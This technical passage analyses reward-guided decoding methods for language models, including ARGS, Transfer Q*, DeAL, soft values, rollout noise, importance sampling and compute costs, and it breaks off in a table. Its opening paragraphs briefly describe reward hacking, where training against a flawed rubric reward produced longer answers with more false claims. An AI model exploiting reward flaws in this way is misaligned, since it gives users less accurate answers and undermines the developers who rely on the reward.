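Errors in scoring fragments and errors in scoring complete answers have different symptoms. When Khanov and colleagues increased the reward weight λ in ARGS, the average reward of the finished answers rose at first and then fell. The same reward model was used to choose the tokens and score the results, so disagreement between that model and people can't alone explain the fall. The researchers suspect that a high λ favours short-term reward, as one would expect if fragment scores predict final scores poorly. If the final reward keeps rising while human judgements get worse, the reward model itself is the more likely cause. Full rollouts address the first problem but can worsen the second, because measuring a flawed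 reward more accurately makes its flaws easier to exploit.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar limit when a model was trained with rewards for meeting a written list of criteria. Its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Using a stronger model to check the answers reduced checking errors, but answers that met the criteria could still get worse overall, because the list didn't penalise some important faults.

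## What the rollout score estimates, and how noisy it is

Choosing a token would not be easy even with a perfect reward model. Each finished answer has one reward, but a candidate token can lead to many finished answers, and each rollout samples only one of them. The ranking of candidates can depend on how their rewards are combined into a single value. With only a few rollouts, it may also depend on which continuations happen to be sampled.

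### The exact rule for the next token

The solution for whole answers, π\*, gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). To find the probability of a next token z, add up π\* over every answer that starts with the prefix s and continues with z. Let c be the text after z. The probability of the prefix and the constant Z(x) are the same for every candidate, so they cancel:

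$$\pi^*(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s, z)\, e^{\,r(s+z+c)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, z)}\Big[e^{\,r(s+z+c)/\beta}\Big]$$

The rule multiplies the token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over rollouts from the reference model. In the question about 91, with β = 1, the reference model follows "No" with the factorisation (reward 3) 40% of the time and with the nonsense about even numbers (reward −1) 60% of the time. The average of exp(r) is then 0.4 × 20.09 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 8.26, compared with 1 for "Yes". Both tokens start at 50%, so "No" gets 8.26/(8.26 + 1), or 89%, which matches the result of adding up complete answers.

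Researchers in several fields have arrived at this rule. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, treat the problem as sampling from a reweighted distribution. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls the expectation an "optimal twist", a term from statistical methods that grow many weighted samples in parallel. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive the rule from reinforcement learning, and their derivation shows why it is so simple. Finding the best decisions under a KL penalty generally requires working backwards from the last step, because what follows each decision can be random. Appending a token has only one possible result. The backward calculation therefore reduces to a single average over reference-model rollouts, so valuing a token for the steered model doesn't require rollouts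 from the steered model.

Zhou and colleagues also express the average on the same scale as the reward:

$$Q(s, z) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, z)}\Big[e^{\,r(s+z+c)/\beta}\Big]$$

This is often called the soft value. It is the highest expected reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any policy for continuing the answer after z could achieve.

### Average reward, soft value and best case

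Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two candidate tokens, A and B. Every continuation of A earns a reward of 1. A continuation of B earns 0 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | **1** | 0.6 |
| Average of exp(r/β) | 7.4 | **81.5** |
| Soft value | 1 | **2.2** |
| Reward of the best continuation | 1 | **3** |

A has the higher average reward, but the exact rule strongly favours B, because exp(3/0.5) is about 403 and even a fifth of that is much larger than the other terms. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, π\* gives B a probability of 92%.

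π\* prefers B, even though B otherwise leads to the good ending only 20% of the time, because π\* also changes the probabilities of later tokens. It would reach the good ending 99% of the time after B, for an expected reward of 2.97. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.77 for this change leaves the soft value of 2.2.

The average reward suits a different objective, which covers one token at a time. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define a token's value as the expected reward if the reference model writes everything after that token, and they train a model to predict it. They prove that the best choice for the one-token objective is to multiply the token's reference probability by the exponential of this value, suitably scaled. In effect, they optimize each token as if steering stopped after it. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive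 than the one for whole answers.

At the other extreme, the best-case value ranks B above A even if the reference model writes the good ending only once in a million attempts. The exact rule at β = 0.5 ranks B higher only if the good ending has a probability above about 1.6%. The soft value always lies between the average reward and the best case, approaching the average as β grows and the best case as β shrinks. In this example, the option with the higher soft value changes from A to B when β falls below about 2.24.

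Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to show that weakening the penalty doesn't correct the error from using average reward. One branch always earns 0.1. The other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.05. As β approaches zero, a rule based on average reward chooses the first branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule earns 1.

They also compared the two kinds of value on competition mathematics problems, using trained predictors to steer Llama 3.1 8B. Steered by the predictor of average reward, the model answered 45.3% of problems correctly at a KL divergence of 26.8 from the reference model. Steered by the predictor of the soft value, it answered 46.7% correctly at a divergence of 8.7.

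The rewards in that test were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both values rise with the chance of success, so they rank tokens identically, but they differ in how strongly they favour one token over another. At β = 0.1, the exact rule favours a token with a 50% success rate over one with 25% by a factor of 2, while exponentiating the average rewards gives a factor of 12. For success rates of 1% and 0.1%, the exact factor is nearly 10, but the average-reward rule gives only 1.1. The average-reward rule exaggerates differences between promising tokens, which could explain some of the extra divergence.

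### Whose continuations count

In these examples, a token's average reward depends on which model writes the rest of the continuation. Token B averages 0.6 with a reference model that usually follows it with a bad ending, but close to 3 with a model that has learned to avoid bad endings.

Transfer Q\* is built on this difference. Chakraborty and colleagues would ideally value a token by the expected reward if the best possible model wrote the rest. No such model is available, so they use their baseline model, which has already been through preference training. In the direct form of the method, developers trained the baseline for the same reward that the user wants, and a token's value is the plain average reward of the baseline's rollouts:

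$$\text{TQ}^*(s, z) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho_{\text{BL}}(\cdot \mid s, z)}\big[r(s+z+c)\big]$$

ρ is a distribution over whole continuations or answers, and $\rho_{\text{BL}}$ is the baseline's. If the baseline were exactly π\* at β = 0.5, the values would be 1 for A and 2.97 for B. The plain average would now favour B, and a single rollout would usually be enough to show it. The difficult part, finding the good ending, would have been done during the baseline's training.

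The selection rule then multiplies the baseline's own probability for the token by exp(TQ\*/α), so the reward counts twice. A perfect baseline already gives B a probability of 92%, and steering it with α = 1 raises that to 99%. Steering moves the output beyond the solution for the original β, towards higher reward and away from the reference model.

The indirect form is for a baseline trained on a different reward, $r_{\text{BL}}$. Suppose that this baseline and an ideal model for the desired reward r both follow the whole-answer formula, with the same reference model and the same β. Dividing one formula by the other removes the reference probability:

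$$\rho_r(y \mid x) = \rho_{\text{BL}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - r_{\text{BL}}(x,y))/\beta}\; \frac{Z_{\text{BL}}(x)}{Z_r(x)}$$

The ideal model $\rho_r$ favours answers that the desired reward rates more highly than the old one did. It need not exist as a trained network, because a weighted average of the baseline's rollouts gives the same expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho_r(\cdot \mid s, z)}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho_{\text{BL}}(\cdot \mid s, z)}[w\, r], \qquad w = \frac{\rho_r(c \mid s, z)}{\rho_{\text{BL}}(c \mid s, z)}$$

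Statisticians call this importance sampling, and w is an importance weight. In tests with artificially altered rewards, Chakraborty and colleagues found that leaving out the weights lowered the average reward.

The weights are harder to calculate than they look in the formula. The two Z constants for complete answers depend only on the prompt, but the corresponding constants for continuations from a candidate depend on that candidate, so they don't cancel when the software compares tokens. Estimating them takes several rollouts. With only one, dividing the rollout's weight by the average weight always gives 1, which removes the correction. The software could calculate the exact weights using a model already tuned to the desired reward, but then it could generate the rollouts with that model and use the direct form.

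### What the Transfer Q\* theorem guarantees

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two bounds for the direct form. The first concerns the suboptimality gap, which is the highest achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the steered output:

$$\text{gap}(x) \;\le\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{sft}}) - \alpha\, h_\alpha(x)$$

In this formula, ρ\* is the distribution that earns the highest reward with no penalty, unlike π\*. $\rho_{\text{sft}}$ is the original model's distribution, before preference training. The term $h_\alpha(x)$ measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities from the baseline's. It is a sum of KL divergences over the positions in the answer, so it is never negative.

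The proof first compares ρ\* with the baseline. The baseline maximises reward minus β times the divergence from the original model, so no other model can beat its reward by more than β times that other model's divergence. Applying this to ρ\* gives the first term. The proof then compares the steered output with the baseline one position at a time. At each position, choosing a steered token and letting the baseline finish improves the expected reward by at least α times the divergence at that position, compared with letting the baseline choose that token too. Adding up these improvements gives the second term.

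The second step gives the more useful guarantee that, with exact values, steering never lowers expected reward below the baseline's. The bound on the gap can be very loose. Since ρ\* always picks the highest-scoring answer, its divergence from the original model is the negative logarithm of that answer's original probability. For a 100-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5, this is 69. With β = 0.5, the first term is about 35, which is uninformative if rewards range only from 0 to 5.

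The other bound limits how far the output can move from the original model, assuming that every reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\text{Alg}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{sft}}) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{T}{\alpha}\right) r_{\max}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{Alg}}$ is the distribution of steered answers. The baseline's training can add up to $r_{\max}/\beta$ to the divergence once for the whole answer, while steering can add up to $r_{\max}/\alpha$ at every token, so the bound grows with length. With β = 0.5, α = 1 and $r_{\max}$ = 5, the bound is 110 for a 20-token answer and 2,510 for a 500-token one. Mudgal and colleagues tested only divergences below 10 because models showed significant signs of overfitting beyond that. The actual divergence may be far below the bound, since many tokens have almost the same value as the other candidates.

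The theorem assumes that the baseline solves its training problem exactly, which real preference training only approximates. It also assumes that the rule can choose from the whole vocabulary, while the algorithm keeps a shortlist of ten. Most importantly, the analysis uses exact expected rewards, while the algorithm scores one sampled rollout per candidate. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the extension to finite samples standard, but they don't carry it out.

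Steering with exact values never does worse than the baseline, but steering with sampled scores can. Suppose the baseline gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the less probable token is worse by 0.1 points. With exact values and α = 1, steering lowers the worse token's probability to 9%. If each score instead comes from one rollout whose reward has a standard deviation of 1, the worse token's probability rises to about 15% on average. Random errors in the scores bring the two probabilities closer together on average, and here that effect outweighs the effect of the true 0.1-point difference.

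### How many rollouts a comparison takes

The usual remedy is to average the rewards of m rollouts for each candidate. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), which scores steps of reasoning about images this way, gives the standard justification that the average approaches the true expected reward as m grows, and that Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error when rewards are bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, 738 rollouts per candidate are enough to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability.

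Choosing the better of two tokens requires only the sign of the difference. If the rewards of both tokens' rollouts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the true averages differ by Δ, the chance of ranking them correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. A 95% chance takes about $2\,(1.645\,\sigma/\Delta)^2$ rollouts for each token. The table uses σ = 1.

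| True difference | Correct with 1 rollout each | Correct with 8 each | Rollouts each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | 98% | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 84% | about 22 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 66% | about 135 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 58% | about 541 |

When two candidates' expected scores differ by 0.1, choosing between them with one rollout each is barely better than tossing a coin. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rollouts needed to tell them apart. A longer shortlist also makes the choice harder. If one of ten candidates is better than the other nine by 0.1, choosing with one rollout each finds it about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

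Some of these failures matter less than others. Choosing a token that is worse by 0.1 lowers expected reward by only 0.1, and at many positions the leading candidates are probably almost interchangeable. Large differences matter more, but a few rollouts are enough to detect them. Small losses can still add up over hundreds of tokens, and one rollout per candidate isn't enough to rule them out.

Like the reward model's errors, sampling noise inflates the winning score. With ten equally good candidates and σ = 1, the winning score is too high by an average of about 1.5 points with one rollout per candidate, 0.5 with eight, and 0.15 with 100. But extra rollouts can't average away an error that the reward model makes on all of them.

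The inflation can change which token is chosen when some candidates' rewards vary more than others'. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while nine others lead to normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one rollout each, at least one of the nine scores higher than the safe token 79% of the time, even though all nine are one point worse on average. Best-of-N would return the whole winning answer, but token-by-token selection keeps only its first token, and later rollouts may not find an ending as good.

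### Rare good endings and unstable weights

The exact rule is even more sensitive to luck than the plain average, because a few high-reward rollouts supply most of its value. In the example with A and B, B's good ending supplies 99% of the exponentiated average but appears in only one rollout in five. A sample of eight rollouts misses it 17% of the time. All eight then score 0, with zero variance, so B looks reliably bad. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) describes this problem in general terms and warns against judging an estimate's accuracy by the variance of the same sample.

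Their main result is that estimating an average under one distribution with samples from another takes roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. This holds when the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary too much under the target. With far fewer samples, the estimate of a normalising constant, which the exact rule needs for each token, usually comes out too low. In the example, the target is π\* after token B and D is 1.54, so exp(D) is about 5, which matches the one-in-five chance of seeing the good ending.

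The number rises quickly as β falls. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, exp(D) is about 2 at β = 1, 7 at β = 0.5 and 3,000 at β = 0.25. Length can have the same effect. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis with repeated yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of "yes" is 50% under the sampling distribution and 60% under the target. A sequence of 100 outcomes then requires about 7 samples, and a sequence of 500 requires about 24,000. Steering that slightly changes hundreds of tokens in a continuation could cause a similar problem.

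These figures mark only where the estimate begins to be usable. At β = 0.5, with the same normal rewards, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 5,400 rollouts, largely because of rare, enormous weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case in which such weights make the mean squared error infinite while the KL divergence stays finite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the typical absolute error may still be moderate in such cases. With bounded rewards, the exact rule's mean squared error is finite, but a small β can still make it very large.

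The weights in indirect Transfer Q\* have a similar weakness. Suppose that, after some candidate, the baseline writes a polite but wrong ending 90% of the time and a blunt but correct one 10% of the time. The desired reward for these endings is 0 and 2, while the baseline's old reward was 2 and 1. With β = 1, the correct weights are about 0.34 and 6.9. The weighted average is 0.1 × 6.9 × 2 = 1.38, which is the expected reward under the ideal model, but a single rollout returns either 0 or 13.8. With α = 1, the selection rule turns 13.8 into a factor of about a million, so one rare rollout would practically determine which candidate is chosen.

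Dividing each candidate's estimate by the total for all candidates introduces a bias, even when each estimate is correct on average. If A and B start out equally probable, the exact rule gives B a probability of 92%. Estimating B's exponentiated average from one rollout gives B 29% on average, and estimating it from eight rollouts gives 78%. Most of the shortfall comes from samples with no good ending.

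Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, analyse this bias in a method that has no reward model. They raise every answer's probability to a power greater than 1, which is equivalent to using the exact rule with the answer's log-probability as its reward. They show that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, then reduce it with the jackknife, a statistical correction that recalculates the estimate with each rollout left out in turn and combines the results. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so for large m, reaching a given level of bias takes far fewer rollouts.

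The correction is less reliable when m is small. For B with eight rollouts, it gives 99% on average. This is higher than the correct 92%, but the uncorrected estimate is too low by a larger amount. If exactly one of the eight rollouts reaches the good ending, the corrected probability is 145%, which the software would have to reduce to a valid value.

Transfer Q\*'s theory averages the rewards and then exponentiates the result, while the exact rule exponentiates each reward before averaging. Both calculations give exp(r/α) when there is only one rollout, so a developer has to choose between them only when using two or more.

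### What greedy rollouts give up

DeAL uses greedy rollouts, which have no sampling noise, but each score is the reward of a single continuation and may be far from the average. If greedy decoding follows B with its more common ending, B scores 0 every time, even though a few sampled rollouts would include the ending with a reward of 3.

Choosing the most probable token at each position doesn't necessarily produce a typical text. If that token has a probability of 80% at every position, a 100-token greedy rollout has a probability of about two in ten billion. Its reward may still be close to the average over all continuations when most of them express the same content in different words. The reward is more likely to be misleading when a minority of continuations contain the correct reasoning or a serious mistake.

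A greedy rollout gives an exact score only when the software will also write the rest of the answer greedily. DeAL's guarantee that the winning score never falls depends on this condition. Sampled rollouts offer no such guarantee, because the model may not write the same ending again.

### How small errors add up over an answer

A selection rule uses its estimates at every position, so an error that is harmless for one token can distort a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. The reference model chooses each letter with equal probability, and the target allows any string without a *c*, so a correct sampler would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time at each position.

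In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's, well within the normal variation of about five. In a string of 10,000, it adds 238, while the normal variation is about 50, so almost every string is visibly different from what the target would produce. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant level.

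This error always points in the same direction. Random sampling errors partly cancel out over many positions, but the bias from dividing noisy estimates by their total doesn't, and neither does the error from greedy rollouts that repeatedly miss the same kind of ending. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler either add a token or delete the last one at each step, with probabilities based on the estimated values. If the rewards of complete answers are exact and each estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value, the distribution of finished answers comes arbitrarily close to the target. In their analysis, the number of steps needed to produce a finished answer is roughly the cube of its length, or the square with an improved version.

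## How the cost grows with answer length and vocabulary size

Averaging over more rollouts makes the scores more reliable, but even one rollout per candidate takes a lot of compute. The number of rollout tokens is proportional to the number of candidates and to the square of the answer's length.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose that every rollout would bring the answer to the same total length, T tokens. When the procedure chooses the token at position t, the candidate itself fills that position, so the continuation model has T − t tokens left to write. With k candidates and m rollouts for each, this position takes k·m·(T − t) rollout tokens. Adding up all the positions gives

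$$N = k\,m\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t) = k\,m\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

or k·m·(T − 1)/2 rollout tokens for every token kept. Doubling the shortlist doubles the total, while doubling the answer's length roughly quadruples it. The table uses one rollout per candidate.

| Answer length T | Candidates k | Rollout tokens | Per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 81,280 | 635 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.24 million | 5,115 |
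| 128 | 32,000 (a whole vocabulary) | 260 million | 2.03 million |
| 128 | 163,840 (a larger vocabulary) | 1.33 billion | 10.4 million |

The 81,280 tokens in the top row would be enough for best-of-N to write 635 complete answers.

These totals grow in proportion to the number of rollouts per candidate. Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two tokens takes 22 rollouts per candidate, which brings a 128-token answer with ten candidates to 1.8 million rollout tokens.

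Early positions use the most tokens because their rollouts are the longest. Choosing the first half of the answer takes about three-quarters of all tokens. Skipping those rollouts would save the most computation, but fragment scores are least reliable at the start of an answer.

Answers vary in length, and the long ones account for most of the rollout tokens. If half of a service's answers have 64 tokens and half have 192, the average is 128, but the rollouts take 25% more tokens than they would if every answer had 128.

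### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Huang and colleagues' estimate of about 30,000 tokens for vocabulary size fits models from 2023 better than current ones. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 for Llama 2 (2023), about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 (2024) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). Vocabulary size barely changes within a model family. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters have almost the same vocabulary, so each rollout takes less compute with a smaller model, but there are about as many candidates to try.

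The table's last row uses the vocabulary of Kimi K3, a model with downloadable parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications and speed tests. At that price, 128 tokens of ordinary output cost a fifth of a cent. Rollouts for ten candidates per position would cost $1.22, and rollouts for the whole vocabulary would cost about $20,000, not counting any charge for input.

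Most of that money would go to scoring tokens that have little chance of being chosen. Under DeAL's rule with λ = 1, a token with a probability of one in a million needs a reward almost 14 points higher to beat a token with a probability near 1. If rewards differ by only a few points, scoring such tokens will hardly ever change the choice.

With a fixed shortlist, a larger vocabulary can reduce computation, because larger vocabularies tend to contain longer tokens and so need fewer of them for the same text. If a new vocabulary reduces the number of tokens per answer by 15%, the number of rollout tokens falls by about 28%.

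### What the token count leaves out

The formula counts every rollout token as equal work, but tokens later in a text take more. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each new token with all the tokens before it. The token at position j appears in a rollout for each of the j − 1 earlier positions, and each time the model compares it with about j tokens. For one candidate and one rollout per position, the number of comparisons is

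$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} j\,(j-1) = \frac{T^3-T}{3} \approx \frac{T^3}{3}$$

With k candidates and m rollouts, the total is k·m times as large. A prompt adds its own length for every rollout token.

Ordinary generation already needs about T²/2 attention comparisons, so rollouts, whose comparisons grow cubically, multiply the attention work by about 2kmT/3. This is only a third more than the factor of kmT/2 for tokens. Attention is also a small part of the computation in short texts. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives formulas for the arithmetic in attention and in the rest of the model. Applied to Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the formulas show that the two amounts become equal only at about 53,000 tokens of context. At 1,024 tokens, attention adds less than 2%.

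The reward model adds k·m·T calls, one for each rollout, and each call reads the prompt and a complete answer. With T = 1,024 and k = 10, there are 10,240 calls, which read 10.5 million answer tokens, twice as many as the continuation model writes. Storing the reward model's results for the shared prefix can roughly halve the number of tokens read. Reading is also faster than writing, because the processor can work on all the existing tokens simultaneously.

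How much this matters depends on the size of the reward model. DeAL's reward model was so small that scoring full rollouts would add only about 4% to the arithmetic of generating them, even without stored results. If the reward model and the generating model each have seven billion parameters, scoring can take more arithmetic than generating.

Memory is a separate limit. To avoid repeating earlier computation, a language model stores some results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, which attention reads at each later token. Singh calculates that Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 MB of cache per token at 16-bit precision. The candidates can share one cache for the prefix, but each rollout needs its own for the tokens that follow.

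At the first position of a 1,024-token answer, ten rollouts take up about 3.4 GB of memory by the time they finish. With a 128-token answer and 32,000 candidates, the rollouts take up 1.3 TB. That would fill 17 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which have 80 GB each, and leave no room for the model. The software could run the candidates in smaller groups, but the user would wait longer.

Some newer models store much less for long texts. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, so only the other 24 contribute to the cubic term. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that the model needs about 24 GiB of cache for a million tokens, compared with about 2.5 TiB for a conventional design with the same number of layers.

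Linear attention reduces the memory needed for long rollouts but can increase it for a large number of short ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the fixed summary takes up about 217 MB, and each rollout needs its own copy because the rollouts contain different text. A 128-token rollout from Llama-3-70B, which uses standard attention, needs only 42 MB.

### Total work and waiting time

Some of this work can run in parallel, which can shorten the user's wait. The rollouts for different candidates at the same position don't depend on each other, so a processor can generate them together as a batch. It must handle the positions in order, because the rollouts for position t + 1 start from a prefix that includes the token chosen at position t. It must also generate the tokens within each rollout one after another.

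A single run of the network, called a pass, produces one more token for every text in the batch. Each position needs one pass to find the candidates and then T − t passes to write the rollouts. The number of successive passes for the whole answer is

$$T + \frac{T(T-1)}{2} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

while ordinary generation needs T. With perfect batching, a 128-token answer therefore takes 64.5 times as long as usual, and a 1,024-token answer takes 512.5 times as long. The number of candidates no longer appears in the formula, but a factor of about T/2 remains, and adding processors to run more rollouts at once won't remove it.

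Batching works well because generating a single text leaves most of the processor idle. At every pass, the processor fetches the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Singh calculates that an H100 generating one text uses only 1/295 of its peak arithmetic capacity. With a batch, the processor fetches the parameters once per pass for all the texts, so ten rollouts should take little longer than one.

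Scoring the whole vocabulary takes much longer because, beyond about 295 texts per batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the time per pass grows in proportion to batch size. On one H100, a pass for 32,000 candidates would take at least 108 times as long as a pass for one text. Multiplying this by the factor of 64.5 for a 128-token answer gives about 7,000 times the usual wait, even if the memory could hold all the rollouts.

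Long texts also make batching less effective. In Singh's analysis, the texts in a batch share the parameters, but each text has its own cache that must be read separately. With ten rollouts from Llama-3-70B, reading the caches takes as long as reading the parameters when each text is about 43,000 tokens long. Keeping a single copy of the shared prefix saves storage, but in this analysis it doesn't reduce the amount of data read.

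The savings from batching also depend on the model's design. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", in which each token uses only some of the parameters. In nearly every layer, it selects 16 of 896 blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. If ten rollouts selected their experts independently, they would use about 148 different ones, and the processor would have to fetch about nine times as many expert parameters as for one rollout. Rollouts from the same prefix probably overlap more than that, but batching still saves less than in a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

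Rollouts of unequal length cause a further delay because the software can't compare the candidates until the longest of the k rollouts finishes. With ten rollouts, the longest can be much longer than the average.

Batching saves less than it appears to for a company that runs a busy service. The service already fills its batches with requests from different users, so ten rollouts for one user take up space that ten other requests could have used. The company therefore pays more for a larger shortlist, even if the user hardly notices the difference.

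### What the published timings measure

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, using a language model and a reward model with seven billion parameters each. Generating 128 tokens took 130.53 seconds with Transfer Q\*, 87.09 with Cascade Reward Sampling, 7.74 with ARGS and 7.28 with their own GenARM, which uses a trained next-token scorer and generates no rollouts. Transfer Q\* took 18 times as long as GenARM, far less than one might expect from 635 rollout tokens per token kept.

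The main reason is that Transfer Q\* didn't generate full rollouts in this test. Xu and colleagues explain that its implementation generates only 20 new tokens after each candidate to reduce computation. With ten candidates, that makes 200 rollout tokens for each token kept. The reward model was still scoring unfinished answers, so the 130 seconds don't measure how long the method would take with the full rollouts its theory describes.

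Batching explains most of the rest. GenARM runs each of its two models once per token, for a total of 256 passes in 7.28 seconds, or 28 milliseconds per pass. Transfer Q\* generated about 25,600 rollout tokens at an average of 5 milliseconds each. A card that takes 28 milliseconds per pass can't generate tokens one at a time that fast, so the ten rollouts almost certainly ran in parallel.

In that case, Transfer Q\* needed 21 successive passes per token kept, or 2,688 for the answer. Each pass took about 49 milliseconds, including its share of the scoring time. Writing ten texts instead of one made a pass only about 1.7 times as long. Similarly, ARGS took only 6% longer than GenARM, even though its reward model scores ten candidates at every position.

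These timings also give a rough estimate of how long full rollouts would take on the same card. A 128-token answer needs 8,256 successive passes, which would take almost seven minutes at 49 milliseconds each. A 1,024-token answer needs 524,800 passes, which would take about seven hours, not counting the extra time each pass takes as the texts get longer.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) report in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* that ordinary lookahead decoding averages 8.62 to 15.35 passes through the language model for each token kept, compared with one for greedy decoding. This figure counts every candidate's passes separately, so it measures total work, and a batched system could have a much shorter wait. The result for Transfer Q\* looks similar but measures something else.

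The settings were also much smaller. Nakshatri and colleagues used three candidates and looked ahead three tokens when generating sentences that had to contain given keywords, and five when generating harmless replies. Multiplying candidates by lookahead tokens gives 9 and 15 passes, and finding the candidates takes one more. Across three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the measured averages were 8.62 to 9.0 on the keyword task and 13.98 to 15.35 on the harmless-reply task. The small shortfall would be expected if some lookaheads reached the end of the text early.

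| Set-up | Rollout tokens per token kept | Successive passes per token kept, if batched | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts, T = 128, k = 10 | 635 | 64.5 | no measurement |
| Transfer Q\* in the test by Xu and colleagues, k = 10, L = 20 | 200 | 21 | 18 times GenARM's time |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, keywords, k = 3, L = 3 | 9 | 4 | 8.6 to 9.0 passes |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, harmless replies, k = 3, L = 5 | 15 | 6 | 14.0 to 15.4 passes |

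Transfer Q\* required more than ten times as much rollout work per token as the most compute-intensive setting in the other study, although the two headline ratios are close, at 18 and 15. With full rollouts for a 128-token answer, even three candidates would require about 190 rollout tokens for each token kept.

Nakshatri and colleagues left the reward function out of their cost calculation because they found its running time negligible next to the language model's. That was reasonable for a program that counts keywords and for the small reward model they used on harmless replies. They acknowledge that a more demanding reward function would slow lookahead methods.

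### Reasoning models and much longer answers

The experiments above used answers of a few dozen to a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models produce far more because they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that switching on extended thinking increased the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, by a factor of 10 to 20. Full rollouts would then require 100 to 400 times as many tokens.

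These traces have no single typical length. Singh describes a broad trend, not a measured average, of reasoning pushing the context for a request from about 1,000 tokens towards 100,000 to a million. Even a 10,000-token answer, near the lower end of this range, would make full rollouts impractical. With ten candidates, it takes 500 million rollout tokens, which would cost about $7,500 at Kimi K3's price, while the answer alone costs 15 cents. At 100,000 tokens, the rollouts would cost about $750,000.

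The wait would be just as impractical. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that leading models took an average of 1.5 to 13.5 minutes to generate output for each task in its test suite. If a model normally took 1.5 minutes to generate a 10,000-token answer, it would take about five days using full rollouts with perfect batching.

Many of those tasks are agentic, meaning the model also runs programs or uses other tools between stretches of text. A full rollout would have to include these actions, because their results determine what the model writes next. Besides generating the tokens counted in the formula, the software would need a separate copy of the working environment for each candidate, and every rollout would have to wait for its tools to finish.

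A developer could leave the reasoning unguided and steer only the final answer. After a 10,000-token trace, choosing among ten candidates at each token of a 300-token answer takes about 450,000 rollout tokens, roughly a thousandth of what steering the trace would take. But if the reasoning has already reached a wrong conclusion, changing the wording of the final answer probably won't correct it.

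## Ways to make the rollouts cheaper

Full rollouts take about k·m·T²/2 tokens. A developer can reduce this by trying fewer candidates, cutting the rollouts short, generating them with a smaller model, or making fewer choices per answer. Each method also changes what the scores measure, and some damage the scores more than others.

### A shorter shortlist

Replacing a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with a shortlist of ten cuts the work by a factor of 3,200. How much accuracy this loses depends on whether the reference model already ranks suitable tokens near the top. DeAL's ten-word news summaries are a case where it doesn't. Huang and colleagues used a shortlist of five and 176 articles for which a person had written a summary that short. They tried putting the length limit in the prompt, enforcing it only through DeAL's score, and doing both. A human annotator judged whether each summary was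 faithful to the article.

| Model | Set-up | Within ten words | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 16% | 79% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | DeAL only | 44% | 48% |
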